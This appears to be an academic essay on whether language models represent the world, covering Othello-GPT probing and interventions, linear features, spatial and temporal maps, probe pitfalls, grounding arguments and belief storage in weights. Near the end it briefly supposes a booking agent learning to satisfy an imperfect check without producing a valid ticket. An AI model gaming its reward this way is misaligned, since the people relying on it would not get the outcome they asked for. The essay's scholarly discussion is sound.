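Goldstein and Levinstein note that such a result could mislead, because the activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from those moves. As a check, Li and colleagues ran the same probes on a network with random weights, which still passes on some information about the moves, and the probes had an error rate of about 25%. The probe evidently couldn't compute the board from just any record of the moves, though a trained network might preserve a clearer record than a random one.

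The intervention is better evidence. Suppose the probe reads square E6 as white, and the researchers want the network to proceed as if it were black. They compute how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from the altered board $B'$ and adjust the activations $x$ to reduce the difference:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

This is gradient descent on the activations rather than the weights, with step size $\alpha$. Li and colleagues had to repeat it over several layers. In one example, when they changed a disc at only one layer, the next layer changed it back, presumably using earlier activations that they hadn't modified.

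If $N$ moves are legal on the altered board, the network's $N$ most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted each move wrongly included or left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained these boards, so the network can't have stored their legal moves.

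### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly, because linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) revised this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The earlier probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

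A linear probe for a disc's colour can fail even when the activations contain everything needed to work out the colour. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's. The disc is black when the product $mt$ is 1 and white when it is $-1$. If the activations hold $m$ and $t$ as separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them, but a linear probe for colour fails because no weighted sum of the two always has the same sign as their product.

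Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for linear probes for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also intervene more simply, turning one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_{\text{mine}}$. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an intervention.

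Nanda and colleagues also traced part of how the network computes the state of the board. Attention heads in the first layer pass information to later positions about which squares have been played. Some heads attend to every other move, and so to only one player's moves. The network also has directions that represent which discs a move has just flipped, and subtracting one of these changed the moves it predicted roughly as expected.

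The network's representation of the board doesn't account for all of its play. If the network first worked out the board and then the legal moves, the board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about halfway through the game, however, the moves were often readable first. As the board fills up after that, all the empty squares are increasingly likely to be legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But altering the represented board in this half of the game still changed the moves, leaving 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that it makes a quick guess in early layers and corrects it later using the board.

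Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the original finding to seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' states to the board without supervision, and highly similar board features across models. They consider this much stronger evidence than that from earlier studies. It makes the original result less likely to be a peculiarity of one small network. But finding that similar features can be decoded from different models isn't evidence that the models use them, and the interventions remain the best reason to think that Othello-GPT uses its own.

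### Are features directions?

Othello-GPT is often used as an example in a wider dispute about the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent properties as directions in the space of activations. On a weak version of the hypothesis, networks represent many properties this way, and there is now plenty of evidence for that. Yetman describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held its activation at ten times the original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it previously would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. An increase that large may push the network well outside its normal range, but the effect was clearly related to the bridge.

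In a strong version, everything a network represents is a direction, so a complete list of directions and their interactions would explain the network. Othello-GPT shows how hard this is to test. For a year, its representation of the board looked like a counterexample, but it became a supporting case when someone probed for a different property. A defender can always hope that the same will happen with the next counterexample. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. They suspect that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

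Some structures don't fit the one-direction picture. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle suits the days because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, but it needs two dimensions. Allowing planes as well as lines would accommodate the circle, but the hypothesis would then rule out less. A network may also follow a rule that no part of it represents. Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thinks it should get its queen out early. This may be a fair description of how the program plays even if nothing in it refers to bringing out the queen.

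None of the accounts in the previous section requires a representation to be a direction in activation space. The dispute over linearity matters because later layers can read linear features with a single matrix multiplication, and because a linear probe can compute less of the answer than a nonlinear probe can.

### Maps of places and dates

Othello is a small world with exact rules. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in Meta's Llama 2 models, which learned from ordinary text. They ran tens of thousands of place names through the models and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude:

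$$(\widehat{\text{lat}}, \widehat{\text{long}}) = Wh + b.$$

The probe's predictions for places left out of the fitting formed a recognisable map of the world. For the largest model, they accounted for about 90% of the variance in the coordinates. The probes were much less accurate for places within New York City. Similar probes recovered the death dates of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date.

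One of their checks suggests that the probe supplied part of the map. When they fitted the probe without any places from a particular country, it did much worse on that country. It tended to put the country in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. The model's activations may well contain the relative layout of places, with the probe learning to convert this layout into latitude and longitude.

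A map that a probe can read may come from simple processing. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that the rough positions of American cities can be recovered from how their names occur together in text, because writers tend to mention nearby cities together. A language model could pick up this pattern as a by-product of learning which words go together. Freire and colleagues count the maps, along with Othello-GPT, as evidence that a network trained only on prediction can acquire inner states that track aspects of the world. This evidence doesn't settle whether Llama 2 uses its maps. Researchers could test that with an experiment like the one on Othello-GPT, shifting the vector for the Eiffel Tower along the probe's "east" direction and checking whether the model then named different nearby cities, a different time zone and a different language.

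### How probes mislead

Hewitt and Liang's test with randomised labels, which they call a control task, measures how much a probe learns for itself during fitting. They give every word in the vocabulary one random label, so that "tower" might always be a 7 and "city" always a 3. Nothing about language could help a probe to predict these labels, so any success comes from memorising which label goes with which word. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

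$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In one comparison, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified parts of speech about 97% of the time. When trained on meaningless labels instead, the linear probe was 26 points less accurate, a difference called selectivity. The other probe's selectivity was less than 5 points. Since this second probe could learn meaningless labels almost as well, its 97% is much weaker evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

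A control task does not reveal when a probe has found the wrong property. Suppose a probe for "this landmark is in Europe" responds instead to names that look French, German or Italian. It would generalise well to new landmarks and do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. A researcher would need test cases that separate the two properties to catch the mistake, such as landmarks in Louisiana with French names. Yetman reports that probes which seemed to detect whether a statement was true failed a test of this kind when researchers tried them on negated sentences.

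Yetman is not very worried by this, because a state that tracks French-looking names still carries information about Europe, just less directly. He compares it with an early visual area of the brain that responds to patterns on the retina, and that other areas use to get information about objects. This is a good defence of the claim that the state carries information, but it is less useful for working out which property the state represents, since the probe's score would be the same either way.

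Interventions can also make a state look unused when the network does use it. Othello-GPT's moves changed only when Nanda and colleagues altered enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still have had access to information from before the change, or that the network may have repaired the damage. Yetman compares this sort of case to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, but that doesn't mean neither had any effect. A researcher who changes one layer and sees no effect should therefore try changing several together.

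### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced the most serious evidence against inferring world models from successful predictions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York City taxi rides. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the models almost always proposed a turn that was possible at that point. Probes could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations. By the standards first applied to Othello-GPT, these models appeared to have learned the street map.

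Vafa and colleagues then asked whether a single map could lie behind the models' answers. If two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination ahead, exactly the same continuations should be possible from both. Writing $C(s)$ for the set of continuations that a model allows after the route $s$, a model with a coherent map should satisfy

$$C(s_1) = C(s_2) \quad \text{whenever } s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \text{ lead to the same state.}$$

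And if two routes lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one route but not after the other. The taxi models often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some running over others at impossible angles.

Because of these flaws, models trained on efficient journeys often failed to find a valid route to the destination when the researchers forced occasional detours. A model trained on random walks through the city coped much better. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games did well on the new tests, while one trained on championship games did not. The best-known Othello-GPT result comes from the version trained on random games. Efficient routes and expert games cover only a small part of what is possible, so a network can predict them well without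 learning the structure of the rest of the domain.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force acting on a planet. If the model had predicted the orbits using Newton's law, in which force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right. But the formula that best fitted its answers was complicated and did not resemble Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

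This is good evidence that the model did not have Newton's law in a form it could easily put to new use, but weaker evidence that it represented nothing about the planets. Johannes Kepler represented the planets' positions and described their orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them by a force. A model might similarly track positions and speeds and continue each orbit from those. The test also depends on further training, which changes the weights, so it shows what a model can readily learn to do with its existing states rather than exactly what those states are.

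In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took models that could already predict Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but they tended to allow the same legal moves as the correct ones. This fits with the shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues suspected in the second half of the game. A network that only has to find legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves now, unless the difference will affect which moves are legal later.

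### Do networks converge on one picture of reality?

If different networks all form inner maps, the maps might come to agree. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they are doing so. Comparing two networks number by number makes no sense, because the networks may have vectors of different lengths and nothing links the tenth number in one to the tenth in the other. Researchers compare patterns of similarity instead. If $f(x)$ is the vector that one network computes for an item $x$, its similarity scores are

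$$K_f(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

and a second network $g$ is aligned with the first to the extent that $K_g$ resembles $K_f$. For instance, a vision model might give similar vectors to photographs of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum and a very different one to a photograph of a banana. A language model is aligned with it on these items if it does the same with their captions.

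Huh and colleagues report that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between their representations of the same items become more similar. The researchers suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the platonic representation after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. If this were right, it would be a striking reason to think that networks represent the world, since it is hard to see what else a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would have in common.

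In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (ICML 2026), Landau and Keren object that alignment is a relation between two networks and doesn't show what either one represents, because Fodor's disjunction problem arises for both. If matching states in two networks respond to dogs and also, in poor light, to horses, finding the same state in a third network would not settle whether these states mean "dog". Freire and colleagues make the related point that networks can have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

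Landau and Keren acknowledge that the hypothesis can be read modestly, as the claim that networks converge on similar statistics of their training data. This reading involves no claim about the ultimate structure of reality. But Huh and colleagues also connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is. To support that connection, Landau and Keren say, one would have to identify the states that carry content, show how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role inside the network. They think a better version of the hypothesis would compare what states do in particular tasks instead of comparing activations in the abstract.

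The convergence claim also faces a statistical objection. According to Landau and Keren's summary, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. For example, if each comparison has a 1% chance of looking impressive by luck, 10 independent comparisons have about a 10% chance of producing at least one lucky match, and 200 have about an 87% chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the effect of size, much of the reported alignment disappeared, though some more modest agreement about local structure remained. They call their revised view Aristotelian, because Aristotle looked for forms in particular things and not in a separate realm.

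The correction does not affect the results on individual networks, such as the finding that Othello-GPT tracks the board, because they did not depend on resemblance to other networks. But convergence no longer looks like a substitute for finding out what each network does with its states.

### The evidence under each account

On the loosest informational account, which requires only positive correlation, all these networks contain representations. Othello-GPT carries information about the board, Llama 2 about where places are, and the taxi models about the current intersection. Dretske's strict account requires a signal to make its content certain, so even a probe that is right about 99.6% of squares does not count as reading information. This standard seems less useful for networks as the experiments improve, and it would probably exclude much of human perception too.

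On structural accounts, the place maps have the right kind of similarity to the globe, but we would still need to know that later layers use the distances. The taxi models fall short on similarity itself, because a model that treats the same intersection differently depending on how the taxi got there does not preserve the relations among intersections, even if a probe can identify each one. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions in each of the leading theories of representation, and for structure they cite work on colours and directions. The taxi results suggest that the structural condition has to be checked separately for each domain.

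Othello-GPT does best on Fodor's requirement that states have effects and combine as they do in ordinary reasoning. Changing one disc from "yours" to "mine" makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the discs around it, and the network's choices change accordingly. Othello-GPT also passes Cao's pragmatic test, since researchers can pick out the state and alter it with effects that make sense given its supposed content. The state also seems to be more than a relay, because it guides moves on boards that no game could produce. Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT meets all four of his conditions. He also thinks a behaviour's robustness depends on the range of situations we are trying to explain. On that view, a taxi model might represent the city if we want to explain ordinary journeys, but not if we want to explain detours.

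Harding's third criterion is that misrepresentation must be possible, and Li and colleagues produced it by making the network work from a false board. A test closer to hers would start with a mistake the network makes by itself. If the network represents one disc incorrectly and proposes an illegal move, correcting its representation of that disc should make the illegal move less likely.

Teleosemantic accounts can easily assign a function to Othello-GPT's states for the discs, because training reinforced legal moves and the evidence from interventions suggests that these states helped to produce them. The content of the states is less clear on these accounts. Training penalised an error about a disc only if it led to a worse prediction, so the network could be wrong about a disc without being penalised if that disc made no difference to any present or future move. Vafa's later experiment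 found that many of the models' errors about the board were roughly of this kind. On a theory like Shea's, then, the network may represent only the features of the board that affect which moves are legal, even though a probe can read nearly every square.

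## Are these representations about the world or only about text?

Writers use the word "Paris" near "Seine" and "Louvre" because the city has that river and that museum. So a state inside a language model that matches the city's location will also match a pattern in how people use its name. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes can't show whether the state is about the location or the pattern, because it carries information about both. In Othello the distinction hardly matters, since the list of moves determines the board. But no amount of text determines where Paris is, and everything written about a city could be wrong. A sceptic will say that the state is only about the text, because the model received nothing else in pretraining and tracking the word's use is enough to predict the next word.

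### The dictionary and the octopus

This worry is older than language models. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to other strings, never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules were in the same position. He proposed connecting their symbols to sensory representations, which he hoped neural networks would supply.

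Many language models learn only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's question therefore arises again, with vectors in place of symbols, and they think it has an answer.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that it doesn't, at least for models trained on text alone. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

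1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A model that learns only from form has no access to what lies outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a model that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. When it sends the signal for "coconut", it seems to be repeating a pattern that means something only to the castaways.

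Bender and Koller expected that the octopus would have no good answer if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their own version of the story the castaways may never notice that they are talking to the octopus. If so, Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour is wrong, but their claim about meaning still stands, since fluent replies could be meaningless to whatever produced them.

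The example also combines questions that need separate answers. The word "coconut" in the octopus's message might refer to coconuts even if no state in its brain does. And a state in its brain might be about coconuts even if the octopus has no idea what the castaways want from it.

### Inheriting reference from speakers

Suppose ants at a picnic leave a trail that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student named Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but he has said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's words are more like Luke's or the ants' trail.

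In their story, Luke has learned about Peano from one false sentence. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet when he writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism, a view they take from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, on which a word's reference can depend on its history in a community of speakers and not on what a particular speaker knows. Their case for language models has four premises:

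1. Luke's word refers to Peano, although Luke has never had any contact with him and has no accurate beliefs of substance about him.
2. It refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. If a language model belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.
4. Chatbots speak and respond in ordinary ways, which is some reason to count them as members.

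Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have established the fourth premise. One objection is that a speaker must intend to use a name as her community does. This intention need not be explicit, since small children refer to people without thinking about speech communities. Perhaps an implicit intention is necessary, and they leave open whether a language model can have one. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models belong to our speech communities but think the models' words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to how intelligible their data are. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also defend reference on externalist grounds in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), but they think the standard theories are too closely modelled on human beings to apply to machines unchanged.

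To show that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, and when he types "Get me out of here!" he presumably wants to get out. We may count him as a speaker for that reason and not because he types fluently. The example therefore answers the worry about isolation but does little to support the fourth premise.

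Inherited reference may also be too easy to have. If a photocopier copies Luke's message, the word "Peano" on the copy still refers to Peano, but nobody would conclude that the photocopier contains a state about him. A language model does more than copy, because it composes new sentences. But to find out whether it has states about Peano, we need to know how it composes those sentences, which we can't learn from the history of the name.

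Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, similarly objects that a chain of use might connect the word "Paris" to a city but doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, inferences and corrections that help speakers settle on the same thing. Training then turns traces of these profiles in text into numerical relations inside the model. This could help explain how a model uses a name, but a profile can't replace the name's history. For example, Luke's profile for "Peano" contains little more than one description, which fits Gödel.

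### Getting a function from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss inner states as well as words. They distinguish referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it is about, from four other relations that researchers call grounding. These connect a word to sensory representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding or to a store of facts. Each connects one representation to another, so none explains how any representation comes to be about the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to the vector grounding problem, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

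Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to show that sensory data alone would not solve the problem. In it, brain implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "coconut" with how coconuts look and what people do with them. But, like a language model, it would be learning from records of other people's dealings with coconuts. The recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

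The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantic theories. An inner state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the thing it is about, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world has shaped text. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". People also rely on indirect connections to the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have learned of it from others, and a language model might be connected to it through people in the same way.

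A defender of Harnad can reply that someone who reads about uranium understands it through words such as "metal" and "heavy", some of which she has connected with things she has seen and lifted. A text-only model has no such connections. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference. Their conditions for reference are met if direct contact with the world occurs anywhere in the chain, whereas Harnad's defender requires the system itself to have that contact.

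The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only the prediction of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to post-training, in which people's rankings partly reflect how truthful a model's answers are. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so they argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements. If the model then says that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, it has failed to perform that function and has misrepresented the tower's location.

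But do the rankings really select for truth? Developers usually fit a separate reward model $r$ to the rankings, then train the language model to produce answers that $r$ scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the loss for the reward model as

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer to prompt $x$ that a person preferred and $y_l$ is the one she ranked lower. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and prefers that answer to "Canberra". If $r$ gives the two answers equal scores, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If it scores "Sydney" two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. Truth doesn't appear in the formula, and a state that tracked what raters believe would earn at least as much reward as one that tracked the facts.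 This is the disjunction problem again.

One could reply that raters usually prefer true answers because they are true, perhaps after looking them up, so a full explanation of why training favoured some states still has to mention the facts. Similarly, children learn capital cities from teachers who occasionally mark a wrong answer right, and we don't conclude that the children's thoughts are about their teachers' opinions. The reply is fairly convincing for facts that raters can easily check, but less so where they judge by what sounds right.

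Even if post-training gives the whole model the function of answering truthfully, not all of its states have that function. A pattern of activations for the Eiffel Tower may have formed in pretraining, and perhaps no rater ever saw an answer that depended on it. Intervening on the pattern could show that the finished model uses it, but not that post-training kept it because of that use.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from showing that a model has referential grounding if this isn't evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that it isn't such evidence. We still gain something more basic, because a state can't be right or wrong about Paris unless it is about Paris.

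### Could structure be enough?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill put less weight on reference. They defend conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts. On a stronger version of this view, the relations among a model's states are enough to determine what those states are about. For example, red is more similar to orange than to green, and people's use of colour words reflects this. A model that learns from their text ends up with states arranged in a similar way, and on the stronger view this makes those states about colours.

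There is good evidence that language models and vision models arrange their representations in similar ways. Jiaang Li and colleagues, cited by Coelho Mollo and Millière, compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images, and found that simple linear mappings could connect the two groups' vector spaces. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear mapping from a vision model's vectors into a language model's input was often enough for the language model to caption images accurately.

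It is much less clear that a matching arrangement is enough for content. Patel and Pavlick's model handled a rotated colour space about as well as the real one, which shows that the relations among colours fit a wrong assignment of words to colours about as well as the right one. The model needed the examples in the prompt to determine which assignment to use. So the relations alone cannot make "red" mean red. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure can leave open what a representation refers to, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

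Words like "and" and "or" may be an exception. Their meaning seems to come entirely from the inferences they allow, so a model that learned those inferences from text could mean by "and" what we mean by it. Piantadosi and Hill's defenders can say that many other words also have a kind of meaning that doesn't depend on reference. They may be right, but we still wouldn't know from this whether a model's internal state is about Paris.

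### Meaning as moves in a practice

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, thinks that an explanation of meaning shouldn't start with representation. According to his inferentialism, a sentence gets its meaning from its role in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. This role includes what entitles someone to assert the sentence, what the assertion commits her to and what it rules out. If you say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, you are committed to its being in France and can't consistently add that it is in Berlin. Brandom explains what words represent in terms of this practice.

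Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism suits language models better than its rivals. They reject truth-conditional semantics, the theory that a sentence's meaning is given by the conditions under which it would be true. In their view, truth for a language model is relative to its training data, so this theory would imply that the model's sentences have no meaning, which they find counterintuitive. Inferentialism also lets them avoid deciding whether models have intentions or consciousness, because it explains content through the norms of a public practice. They think human feedback gives language models such norms.

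Arai and Tsugawa's argument against truth conditions assumes that the models' sentences are meaningful, which Bender and Koller's argument calls into question. They also confuse how a model arrives at a sentence with what would make the sentence true. All of Luke's data support the claim that Peano proved the theorem, but the claim is false because of what Peano and Gödel did. Arai and Tsugawa go on to propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, which has to explain how raters who all agreed that Sydney was the capital of Australia could still be wrong.

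The models' skill at inference doesn't favour inferentialism either, because someone who thinks that a model represents cities would also expect it to infer that a tower in Paris is in France. Evidence of inner maps is compatible with Brandom's view, since he can allow that some mechanism produces a speaker's moves, but it counts against Arai and Tsugawa's further claim that language models process language in a fundamentally anti-representationalist way. They acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and the models' inner workings, and say that their claims need more empirical support.

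Besides inferring one sentence from another, participants in Brandom's practice report what they see, act on what they conclude and hold each other responsible for what they say. A text-only model can infer that the water is hot from the statement that the kettle is boiling, but it can't look at the kettle. A rater can correct a model, but that doesn't show that the model has taken on a commitment, and Rhee denies that language models take responsibility for what they say. By Brandom's standards, then, a text-only model has learned at most part of the practice.

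### Three systems

A base model that has only learned to predict text is the hardest case for anyone who thinks these systems represent the world. Bender and Koller's argument applies to it without modification. Its words might inherit reference from the training text, but a system that only continues documents has a weak claim to belong to a speech community. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. The argument from function is also weak here, because pretraining can reward a false continuation as readily as a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone might give a model's states the right function in narrow formal domains, such as board games, where predicting the next move depends on tracking the board.

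A model can also learn from photographs. Bender and Koller's definition of form covers a picture of a printed word but not a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, so such a model does not learn from form alone. One common method trains the model to tell whether an image and a caption belong together, and the model learns to give similar vectors to the tower's photograph and its caption. The pictures rule out rotated assignments of colour words, since "red" now has to match the pixels in photographs of red things. They also provide some of the sensory connections that Harnad wanted.

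Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that learns to match captions with photographs might represent only patterns of pixels. One could likewise ask whether a brain represents only the patterns of activity it receives from the retina. A teleosemantic theorist would decide both cases by asking what the states have the function of tracking.

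The case for representations about the world is stronger for an agent whose training depends on the results of its actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands is not enough, because this does not change the history of the model's own states. They are more interested in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with data on the robot's movements and body position. Some of these systems' states survive training because they help to choose actions that have the right effects on the world.

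Software agents can have a similar history. Suppose one learns to book train journeys and receives a reward of 1 if the traveller ends up with a valid ticket to Paris and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on something other than opinion, so a rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia can't affect it. The agent might still learn to satisfy an imperfect check without getting a usable ticket, so the disjunction problem remains. Checks that occur only when people use the agent don't change its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function that involves the world. An agent that reads an error message and tries again may also acquire such a function, but only for that run.

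AI assistants in 2026 typically learn from human feedback, and many also process images and use tools, so Bender and Koller's premise that models learn from form alone is false of them. Their octopus thought experiment is still a good reason not to infer meaning from fluent replies. Harnad's demand to explain how symbols connect with things also still applies, and the argument from function gives the best answer so far, but we have to make that argument separately for each subject. Training an agent to book trains does not help ground its states about Napoleon, which still depend on text and perhaps on raters' judgements.

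The contents also don't have to match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track whatever features of the world matter for prediction or reward, even if people have no word for them. For example, the booking agent's state for "Paris" might track the stations where a Paris ticket is valid. These could include an airport outside the city but leave out a neighbourhood where no train stops.

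## How is a fact stored in a network's weights?

A language model's internal state that represents the Eiffel Tower exists only while the model is processing text about the tower. Between conversations, only the weights remain. If the model has a lasting belief about where the tower is, that belief must be stored in the weights, which are a very long list of unlabeled numbers. Long before language models, three philosophers argued that some networks contain nothing that could count as a separate belief.

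In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built their argument around two tiny networks. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a sentence coded as eight digits for an animal and eight for a feature, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

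Network B learned the same sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from A's in many places, and no part of B corresponded to the added sentence. These differences may not all come from that sentence, since two training runs on identical sentences would also end with different weights if they began from different random values. More importantly, each network reuses its weights across sentences rather than storing each sentence separately. Network A has only 68 connections, and many of them contribute to every verdict.

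Common sense, by contrast, treats beliefs as separate causes. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. When he concludes that the butler is lying, he may be relying on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and we assume that one of these answers is correct. We also assume that people can lose beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

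Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for this set of assumptions, which holds that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause other beliefs and actions. In Network A, they argue, it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur contributed to the output about cats' paws, because the same weights encode both. They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, then people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They take no position on whether it does. Language models certainly use the same weights to store many facts, so the argument challenges the idea that a language model has stored beliefs.

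### Can a scattered state be a cause?

Some critics looked for beliefs in Network A's activations. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern is specific to that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they think it can't be separated from all the network's other dispositions, so it can't be active on one occasion and inactive on another.

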